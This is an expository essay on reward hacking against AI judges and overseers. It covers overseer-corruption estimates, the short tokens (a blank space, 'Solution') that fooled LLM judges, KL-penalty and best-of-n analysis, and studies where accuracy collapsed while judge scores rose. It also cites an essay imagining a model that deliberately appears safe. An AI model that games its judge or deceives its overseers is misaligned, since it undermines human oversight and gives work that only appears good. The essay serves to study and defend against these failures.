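Even one answer from a short list can have a large effect. An Oracle needs only 5 bits to name one of 32 companies as a good investment, but investors who hear the answer may buy the shares and make the prediction come true. The effect on the share price depends on how many investors are listening. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, avoids the problem by giving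 rewards only when nobody reads the answer.

### How much text could corrupt an overseer?

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses at the length of a dangerous message. He imagines a system in which many copies of a human overseer each answer small queries. The overseer is a thoughtful person whom colleagues have briefed on every risk they can think of. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes the overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

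These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. A *low-bandwidth overseer* only ever sees inputs from a set small enough to be safe. The footbridge assessment, at 2,600 bits, is 26 times as long as the 100-bit messages that Christiano considers unsafe. By his standard, it is unsafe for an engineer to read even a short paragraph, or for anyone to read a legal memo or a research proposal.

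However, Christiano is counting random draws and not the members of a fixed list. He imagines someone producing queries at random by methods that aren't malicious, and defines the complexity of a query *Q* as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where *μ(Q)* is the probability of drawing *Q*. An attack of 100 bits is one that would turn up about once in 10³⁰ draws. He also applies the measure to a source of queries, by finding the query whose probability the source raises most compared with random drawing. A source that writes exactly as the random method does has a complexity of zero, even if all its texts are 1,000 words long. Length alone therefore doesn't make a text dangerous, because the danger depends on how strongly something selects it. The 2,600 bits are roughly the most selection that a typical assessment could contain, and ordinary prose contains far less.

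The guesses are also about turning a conscientious person against a project, which should take much more than getting a reviewer to give an 8 instead of a 7. A message too short to corrupt anyone might still raise a score by a point, so the lower threshold isn't a safe length for outputs that a judge scores.

Christiano thinks people could test the lower threshold. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that people who look for attacks find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by ten people would then equal 20 million to 2 billion random queries. He would be surprised if 100 million random queries contained an attack on a careful overseer, though he bases this on intuition rather than on such a search.

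### Why bits don't limit effects

A channel's bandwidth doesn't determine what any single message does. A fire alarm carries one bit, and it can empty a building.

Control theory does connect information with influence, though in a different way. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as reducing uncertainty about the state of a system. They measure the uncertainty by its entropy, *H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*, where *p(x)* is the probability that the system is in state *x*. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the system, and a *closed-loop* controller observes it first. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

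ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here *ΔH_closed* is the uncertainty that a closed-loop controller removes, and *ΔH_open* is the most that an open-loop controller could remove. *I(X; C)* is the information that the controller's action *C* carries about the system's initial state *X*. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that can't see the state leaves the system just as uncertain whether or not it switches. A controller that sees the state has one bit of information and can always produce a 0. But if the controller could also set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it wouldn't need to see the state to do this.

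Judges can resemble either case. Suppose half of all reviewers like citations and dislike praise, while the other half have the opposite tastes. A policy that doesn't know who will read its assessment can't reliably please them, but one bit of information about the reviewer would let it choose correctly. If all reviewers give an extra point for a confident tone, however, the policy needs no information about the individual reviewer. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* compares open-loop control to a throttle or a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever state the car is in. Their earlier paper proves that an open-loop controller can do no better than repeat its single best action, as a policy does when it puts the same winning phrase into every assessment.

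A narrow channel limits how much a controller can gain by tailoring its message to a particular judge. With only ten possible actions, a controller can use at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the judge, so adapting its action to that judge can add at most 3.3 bits of control. Restricting the list of permitted outputs puts no comparable limit on the effect that the best single message would have on every judge.

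The policy needs general knowledge about judges to find that message, and a language model already has much of it from the persuasive writing in its earlier training. The policy then learns from the scores what is specific to the judge in use. If the judge is frozen, this information never goes out of date.

The theorem is about uncertainty, and Touchette and Lloyd call limiting uncertainty a prerequisite for control, not the whole of control. A sentence that makes every judge give a 0 removes as much uncertainty as one that makes every judge give a 9. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions. But applying any of this to a judge reading prose is an analogy, since nobody can write down the probabilities of a judge's states of mind.

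### A blank space as an answer

Experiments show how much a very short message can influence an AI judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges with a seemingly easy task. The judge receives a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and outputs "yes" if the response agrees with the correct answer or "no" if it doesn't. The policy's reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the score is a single bit.

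The researchers found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

They then tested ten such messages on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were phrases that usually introduce a solution, including the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Choosing one of the ten takes 3.3 bits, as much as the footbridge judge's digit carries. None of the messages answers any question, so every "yes" from a judge was a mistake. The questions came from five collections, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning.

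| Judge | Average rate of false "yes" verdicts | Highest rate for one message on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 32B judge | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude-4's worst result came from the blank space, which it accepted as the solution to more than half of a set of secondary-school mathematics problems. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial judges in the table, so their exact rates matter less than the fact that judges which usually mark well can have such a weakness. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

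To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded examples and trained two Qwen models on the combined set. The added sentences included none of the ten test messages. The retrained 7B judge almost never accepted an empty answer, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. A judge of the same size trained on those alone accepted empty answers at an average rate of 1.1 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the untrained model. The added sentences had more effect on the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

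The repair covers phrases that open a solution. Zhao and colleagues point out that cues can also come at the end, such as words that suggest the writer has checked the result, but they leave these to future work. They also found that a judge could accept a message similar in meaning to a known one. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16.1 per cent of the arithmetic questions.

Some obvious defences were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Hiding the question from the judge worked better in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, it cut the rate on primary-school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero, but on one collection of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Hiding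 the question may have helped because a judge that sees it alongside an empty response solves the problem itself, then compares its own solution with the correct answer. The empty response would then be steering the assessment as well as benefiting from a mistake.

A message can also be short because it only marks one of several options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* describes tests in which language models could pay to reveal information before making a choice. Mild cues, such as a default option or a recommendation, could dominate the models' behaviour, and the models responded to these cues differently from people. Adding examples of more human-like decisions to the prompt did little to remove this sensitivity.

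### Steering people with a few bits

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a trained system can steer people through very restricted channels. In its first experiment, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, an AI adversary sets which squares will give a reward. It is trained to make the player prefer one particular square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The player sees only the result for the chosen square, which carries at most one bit per round. Over a game of 100 rounds, that is at most about as much information as 38 words of English.

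The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played without the adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network, and tested it on 157 new people. These players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice them.

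How well this worked depended on what the adversary knew about the learner it was trying to influence. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary in the same way against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, which it got to choose the target option 73.4 per cent of the time. When they exchanged the two adversaries in simulation, the rates dropped to 55.2 per cent for the algorithm and 58.1 per cent for the imitation of human players. The channel was the same in every case. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality would suggest this pattern, in which information about the learner makes the difference.

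The second experiment used an open-loop adversary, which had information about how people behave in general but not about what the current player was doing. Players had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary could only control where the rare shapes appeared in the sequence of 350. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is modest, but the adversary used the same strategy for every player.

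The third experiment bears most directly on Christiano's lower threshold. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount. Five options over ten rounds allow about 9.8 million sequences of repayments, or 23 bits, which is less than the 27 bits that Christiano considers fairly safe. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments to win the investor's trust, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, used the same five options to encourage people to invest more and then shared the proceeds.

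None of these players turned against their employer or abandoned their principles, so the experiments don't contradict Christiano's guess about attacks. But they show that 23 bits can change what people do with their money, when something has optimized those bits using a good model of those people.

### What a short list secures

If a policy has only 32 permitted answers, then for a frozen judge and a fixed question, *J(o)* is a table with 32 entries. Developers can have the judge score every answer, compare the scores with ground truth, and correct or remove any answer that the judge overrates. This protection doesn't depend on what the policy knows or how long it trains, because the policy can't send an answer that isn't on the list. Simplicity and weak optimization pressure don't provide this guarantee.

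The check has to cover the questions as well as the answers. When the policy's whole response was "Let's solve this problem step by step.", the judge o1 accepted it for 0.9 per cent of the olympiad problems Zhao and colleagues used, but for 37.3 per cent of the primary-school ones. With 32 answers and 1,000 bridge designs, developers would have 32,000 cases to check, which is easy if the judge is a model and laborious if the judges are engineers. If the judge is a person who remembers earlier answers, developers would also have to check sequences of answers. In the investment game, the adversary gained its advantage from the order of its repayments, none of which was manipulative on its own.

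Limiting the policy to a short list of answers also removes most of an assessment's value. Developers could ask the policy which of 32 parts of the footbridge will fail first, and engineers could test the answer on a model of the bridge. But the policy couldn't explain its choice or warn them about a kind of failure that nobody had listed.

Christiano hopes to get around this by breaking large questions into small ones that a low-bandwidth overseer can safely answer. By his measure, a smaller question is simpler if it could have come from many larger ones. For example, "When did it happen?" could be part of an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about 5 bits of the original. He accepts that the system will lose some abilities. For example, it would have to translate a sentence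 without any translator seeing all of it, and might recommend a dictionary instead of providing a translation.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together here, as with two Oracles. Christiano's example is a system that first asks what the user wants and then asks which action is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but together they can set off the kind of optimization that he wants the overseers to prevent. A judge who works with fragments may also miss ordinary mistakes. If the footbridge assessment is cut into 100 strips of ten words, no one who reads a single strip can tell whether the conclusion follows from the load calculations.

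Developers can choose a looser limit, and it may help. In one experiment, a word limit was enough to stop a critic model from hacking its judge. But a limit of 38 words still allows about 10³⁰ ordinary English texts. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need about 5 × 10²⁴ working years to read them all, so developers who use such a limit depend on which of these texts training happens to find.

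## How much optimization does it take to find and amplify a judge's weakness?

A judge's weakness affects training in two steps. Training finds the weakness when the policy happens to write an output that benefits from it and the judge scores that output. Training then amplifies the weakness if the algorithm makes such outputs more common. The initial rarity of these outputs affects the two steps very differently, so "weakly optimized" can mean that training is unlikely to find a weakness or that it will only slightly amplify one it has found.

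### Finding a weakness

Suppose the footbridge judge adds a point whenever an assessment claims that an independent office has verified the loads. If each output contains this claim with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *N* outputs include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A training run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 scored outputs per step produces 1,228,800 outputs. If the policy's habits stayed as they were at the start, the run would give these results:

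| Starting frequency | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 123 | almost 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A claim that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many outputs to find. Rarity therefore offers protection, and developers who know the starting frequency can calculate how much.

One appearance of the claim may not be enough to make it common, because a single update might raise its frequency only slightly. If the frequency starts at one in a million and triples with each appearance, the policy writes on average a million outputs before the first appearance, another 333,000 before the second and 111,000 before the third. The waits add up to about 1.5 million outputs, two thirds of them before the first appearance. The claim could also disappear if updates on other outputs lower its frequency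 between appearances.

A weakness is much easier to find if exploiting part of it also raises the score. Suppose two phrases each appear in one assessment in 1,000 and appear together in one in a million. If each phrase alone adds half a point, the run will include each about 1,200 times, and training can reinforce them separately. If only the combination raises the score, the run may never include an example to reinforce. The delivery robot was unlikely to learn persuasion because half a message on the pavement earned it no reward.

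### Amplifying it

Developers often limit how far training moves a policy from the model they started with. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(o) ln[π(o)/π₀(o)],

where *π₀(o)* is the starting model's probability of writing output *o* and *π(o)* is the new policy's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Training then aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty,

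Σ π(o)J(o) − β KL(π‖π₀),

and the number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. A small β allows a lot of optimization pressure.

One can work out the best possible policy exactly. Define

π*(o) = π₀(o) exp(J(o)/β) / Z,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *J(o)* = β ln[π*(o)/π₀(o)] + β ln *Z*. If we put this into the quantity that training maximizes, it becomes

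β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Its probabilities are the old ones multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same formula, with λ in place of 1/β, as a simplified stand-in for training a model's weights.

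Suppose the claim about the independent office initially appears in 1 in 10,000 outputs and earns those outputs one extra point, while all other outputs score the same.

| β | Old probability multiplied by | New frequency | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% | 9.2 |

When β is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, the policy goes from making the claim in one assessment out of 70 to making it in most of them. A developer who tested at 0.2 would have little warning of this. The result depends on the score advantage divided by β, so a half-point advantage at β = 0.05 has the same effect as a full point at 0.1.

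Rarity makes the claim much harder to find, but only slightly harder to amplify. For the claim to appear in half of all outputs, the advantage divided by β must equal ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*], where *p* is the claim's starting frequency. This ratio is 9.2 for a frequency of 1 in 10,000, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. Going from one in a million to one in a billion therefore makes the search a thousand times longer but raises the required ratio by only 50%.

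The formula describes an ideal optimizer that takes every possible output into account. At β = 0.04, it predicts that a claim that starts in one in a billion outputs will spread to 98.6 per cent of them. But real training can only amplify what it has sampled, and the training run above would have about one chance in a thousand of ever sampling that claim. The obstacle to amplifying a very rare weakness is therefore finding it.

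If developers use no penalty, the length of training limits optimization in a similar way. Suppose each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(η*J(o)*), where η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After *t* steps, the policy is the same as the optimum for β = 1/(η*t*). Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a heavy penalty, at least for this idealized algorithm.

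A frequency of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever the score. But Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every permitted text of finite length some positive probability, even if no practical amount of sampling would produce it. Only a rule that forbids the text, such as a list of permitted answers, makes its probability exactly zero.

### Choosing the best of many

Keeping the highest-scoring of *n* outputs applies optimization pressure without any training. The KL divergence of this *best-of-n* method follows from a short calculation. Rank all the outputs the model might write by score, and let *u* be the share that score lower than a given output. For one random output, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *nu*^(*n*−1). The divergence is therefore

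∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) ln[nu^(n−1)] du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 2.0 nats for *n* = 20 and 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,024. It grows slowly because each additional nat takes almost three times as many outputs.

The calculation assumes that no two outputs tie. If some do, the formula gives only an upper limit, as Wahi notes, citing a proof by Beirami and colleagues. Ties make a large difference in the footbridge example. The best of 1,024 assessments contains the claim about the independent office with probability 1 − 0.9999^1,024, or 9.7 per cent. Training at β = 0.1 reaches 69 per cent with a divergence of 5.7 nats, and the formula gives a slightly larger divergence for best-of-1,024. But nearly all the assessments tie, so the actual divergence of best-of-1,024 is only about 0.6 nats.

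Best-of-*n* can raise the frequency of any trait at most *n*-fold, and it doesn't change the model. But it repeats the search for every question. If developers use best-of-1,024 on 1,000 questions, they sample about as many outputs as were sampled in the whole training run, and a weakness that one output in a million exploits will on average determine the chosen answer to one of those questions.

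A third method is to revise the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task, and keep the revisions that raise the score. A revision can change how often a trait appears across all outputs at once. In a working system that Wahi describes, a new version of a prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the model's weights stayed the same. The share of outputs whose stated reasons satisfied the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

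Combining the methods multiplies their effects. If a revised prompt raises the frequency of the claim about the independent office from 1 in 10,000 assessments to 1 in 100, the best of 100 assessments will contain it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under the old prompt. If developers then train a new model on the chosen assessments, the tendency to make the claim becomes part of its weights. A test of only the last step compares the new model with outputs that already had the fault.

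### A search that nobody intends

None of these calculations requires the policy to represent the judge as having a weakness. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about AI safety, pointed this out in a discussion of reward design. Paul Christiano had hoped that an overseer could defend itself against a hostile AI system by being smarter than the system and watching it think. If the system began to plan an attack, the overseer would see the plan and could prepare.

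Wei Dai replied that this doesn't help if the attack comes from the training process. The system might be thinking about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. It would think that way because earlier versions that did so received high scores. An overseer who read its thoughts would find no hostile plan because none exists. In the footbridge case, the policy may have learned to mention an independent office without modeling how the sentence affects the reader.

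Developers who find no sign of scheming in a policy's reasoning therefore haven't shown that it earned its scores without exploiting the judge. Wei Dai also suspected that systems rarely exploited their judges in practice only because developers had used too little computing power to find the judges' weaknesses. If he was right, a good record under light training is weak evidence of how a system will behave under heavier training.

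Christiano agreed that one could try to keep the policy close to a model that imitates people, using either a KL limit or a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of the imitating model's outputs. Such a quantilizer can make any trait at most 100 times as common, so the claim about the independent office could rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 100. He thought these measures were tricky but might help.

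His larger point was that developers have to repair the judge's weaknesses anyway. Searching through many options for the one an evaluation rates highest is a good way to solve problems, and he expected that a system would need to do this once deployed to compete with others. His own plan for training AI systems also relied on such searches. He mainly hoped to make the overseers more secure by breaking questions into small parts.

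Wei Dai answered that a search by an overseer is probably safer than a search by the training process, because an overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to consider and which kinds to avoid. The training process searches blindly, and its designers have to choose the safeguards for every case in advance. He also quoted Christiano's admission that breaking up questions removes only the weaknesses that come from the human overseer, not those that arise when a model learns to imitate the overseer.

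This answer seems right about training, but Christiano's difficulty remains. A developer who gives up training on a judge's scores but then uses the same judge to pick the best of 1,024 outputs restores much of the search.

Another participant was more optimistic because training changes a model gradually. They suggested that developers could save the model at many stages, have a strengthened version of an earlier model inspect the later ones, and retrain from a point before an attack developed. Wei Dai objected that training may be simple but can use far more computing power than the model does, so it would eventually find every available attack. The participant agreed but thought there would be time to catch each attack. Wei Dai doubted that future training methods would stay so gradual.

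The tilting formula gives some idea of how much time an inspector would have to act. If β falls so that 1/β grows steadily, the claim about the independent office takes about as long to rise from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 100 as it does to rise from 1 in 100 to half. An inspector who reads 100 assessments at each stage will probably miss the claim during the first period and see it early in the second. That leaves time to act if the inspector recognises the claim as unfounded, but an inspector with the same weakness as the judge would approve of it at every stage.

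Another proposal from these discussions is that the judge spend more effort on each output as the number of outputs grows. If some finite amount of effort exposes every deceptive output, the judge might be able to keep catching them however many outputs there are. The proposal's proponent described this as a hope that still had to be worked out.

### When more optimization helps

A judge can make errors without the policy getting worse. If it scores every assessment exactly two points too high, it still ranks them perfectly, so the highest-scoring one is the best. Whether errors make the policy worse depends on how they relate to quality among the outputs that optimization favours.

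Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a judge model that people's preferences have trained to produce a numerical score. The three researchers treated one large reward model as ground truth, trained smaller ones to predict its scores, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while ground truth rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in ground truth roughly followed

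d(α − γd) for best-of-n, and d(α − γ ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants α and γ that they fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger judge models allowed more optimization before the decline.

These curves describe one experimental setup that used a model as ground truth, and not every imperfect judge produces a peak. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues studied selection among outputs and identified conditions under which results improve steadily, peak and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and later improve.

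A small example in Wahi's paper shows how the effect of optimization depends on which outputs the judge misjudges. A model writes five kinds of output with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent. Their true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One judge gives its highest score, 1.0, to the rarest kind. Another gives its highest score, 0.9, to the most common kind, which is worthless. The following averages come from applying best-of-*n* to these figures.

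| Outputs to choose from | True quality, if the judge overrates the rarest kind | True quality, if the judge overrates the most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the judge that overrates the rarest kind, choosing from eight outputs more than doubles the quality, but choosing from 100 leaves it slightly below its starting level. With the other judge, even choosing between two outputs lowers the quality. Weak optimization protects only against rare errors. If the judge overrates something the model already does very often, developers can't infer from a small *n* or a large β that optimization is safe.

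Staying close to the starting model does limit how much the judge's error can grow. If the error always lies within a range of width *M*, then the average error changes by at most

M √(KL/2).

For the claim about the independent office, *M* is 1 point. At β = 0.2 the limit is 0.17 points, while the actual change is 0.015. Beyond 2 nats the limit exceeds *M*, the largest possible change, so the formula guarantees nothing. Best-of-*n* reaches 2 nats at *n* = 20. Wahi also constructs a case in which the policy that moves further exploits the judge less, because it moves away from the output that the judge overrates. Distance therefore limits how much damage is possible but doesn't predict how much will occur.

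### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can control the judge's errors depends on how rare the largest ones are. An error is *light-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than *t* falls at least exponentially as *t* grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score but are no better than the starting model.

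The normal distribution has light tails. In the earlier model, where quality and error are independent and normal with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the optimal policy raises average quality by σ_q²/β and average error by σ_e²/β. Halving β doubles both increases, so error still accounts for the same share of the gain, and more optimization keeps producing better work.

If the judge's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can get a huge average score from a few outputs. Suppose the judge overrates one in *t*² of the starting model's outputs by more than *t* points, so errors of more than a million points occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy produces such an output one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score rises by about 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats because the two differ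 so rarely. If the probability of an error larger than *t* were *e*^(−*t*) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty on KL divergence can't stop training from favoring the largest errors.

Another example shows why adjusting β doesn't solve this. Suppose a model is equally likely to write each of 1,000,001 sentences. A million are ordinary, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one is adversarial and scores 100,000. Someone who picks at random among the sentences that score above 99 will get the adversarial one about once in 10,000 picks. With a KL penalty, keeping the adversarial sentence below 1 per cent of the output requires a β of nearly 11,000. At that setting, the policy is less than 1 per cent more likely to write the best ordinary sentence than the worst, so it has learned almost nothing. If β is small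 enough to noticeably favour the better ordinary sentences, the policy writes the adversarial one almost every time.

A cap on the score removes such extremes. The footbridge judge can't give more than 9, so its errors are never heavy-tailed. But a cap doesn't make an imperfect judge safe to optimize against. The favourable theorem concerns quality that can rise without limit, and in Wahi's example optimization destroys the quality even though no error exceeds 0.9, because the highest-scoring outputs are bad.

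The evidence is fairly reassuring for reward models whose scores have no cap. Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. But they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and may appear in future sources of reward. For example, if a judge scored the footbridge design by predicted financial savings, its scores would have no natural upper limit.

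Even when a judge's errors have a heavy tail, training can amplify only the outputs it finds, and an output that occurs once in a trillion won't turn up among 1.2 million. A heavy tail doesn't make rare outputs easier to find, but it makes their errors much larger. If errors larger than *t* points occur once in *t*² outputs, the largest error in a run of 1.2 million will typically be about 1,000 points, compared with about 5 if errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

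### Staying close to a trustworthy writer

The KL penalty keeps the system close to a starting model that, in practice, only predicts what people would write. This is less reassuring than keeping it close to a model that behaves exactly like someone the developers trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that a KL limit to such a predictive model becomes unreliable for an advanced system, at least when the model predicts by Bayesian reasoning from a trusted person's behaviour.

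*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training a good imitator makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small, but safety would require KL(policy‖trusted) to be small, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

Suppose a trusted engineer would never claim that an independent office had verified the loads unless it had, but the imitator makes this false claim once in 10,000 assessments. By the first measure, the imitator is almost perfect, with a divergence of 0.0001 nats. Because the judge's scores favour the false claim, training at β = 0.2 can raise its rate to 1.5 per cent while the policy diverges from the imitator by only 0.06 nats. The policy's divergence from the engineer is infinite, because it does something the engineer never would. The penalty only keeps the policy close to the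 imitator, which already makes the false claim occasionally.

In the setting that the 2024 version analyses, developers need a fairly tight limit on the divergence to keep the system from reaching nearly the highest possible reward, but such a limit also restricts how much the policy can improve at its task. Cohen and colleagues observe that all the leading language models of the time relied on this kind of penalty. The proof is about idealized Bayesian predictors, though, and doesn't establish how tight the limit must be for any particular language model.

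### Capability and the starting frequency

All these results depend on how often the policy writes judge-directed text before the judge has scored anything. At β = 0.2 and with an advantage of one point, a trait that starts in one in a million outputs ends up in 0.015 per cent of them, one that starts in 1 in 10,000 ends up in 1.5 per cent, and one that starts in 1 in 100 ends up in 60 per cent. Increasing the starting frequency a hundredfold has almost as much effect as halving β did in the earlier example, without any stronger training.

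More capable models probably have a higher starting frequency. *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how AI training could end in a takeover, imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers designed and trained it and knows a good deal about their psychology. The essay argues that such a model would score best by deliberately appearing safe. Alex plans, but the starting frequency can rise without planning, because a more capable model probably learns more from the persuasive writing in its earlier training. Later models may also learn from the published list of ten messages that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judges.

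Whether this makes judged training more dangerous depends on what else improves. A better model also writes more good assessments, and a better judge gives less credit for false assurances. If the score advantage of a false claim falls from one point to half a point, then at β = 0.2 a starting frequency of 1 in 100 rises to only 11 per cent instead of 60. Anyone who considers judge influence negligible must expect the advantage to shrink at least as fast as the starting frequency grows. *Without specific countermeasures* offers a reason to doubt this but doesn't measure it, and the starting frequency of a model from several years ago is poor evidence about a current one.

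## What happens when language models are trained against AI judges?

Researchers can check how reliable a judge's scores are by training a policy on problems with known answers, without using those answers in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores. The policy was a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training.

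The judge reads the policy's written solution, but not its private reasoning, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the score is the share of favourable verdicts. The judge can solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The policy starts by solving slightly fewer but soon solves more, so the experiment resembles a company using its previous model to train its next one.

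### Accuracy rises and then falls

The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, while its score kept rising. A policy that learned from the true answers peaked at 77.3 per cent. The judge's verdicts also became less informative. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they do no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily during training, although the judge never changed.

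The same pattern appears with other models and tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on primary-school word problems. The score was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy climbed from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly as it did when solutions were scored against the true answers. When they continued training for far longer, accuracy collapsed while the score kept rising. Averaging the scores of four different judge models made the curve smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the trained model learned to produce phrases that most of the judges accepted.

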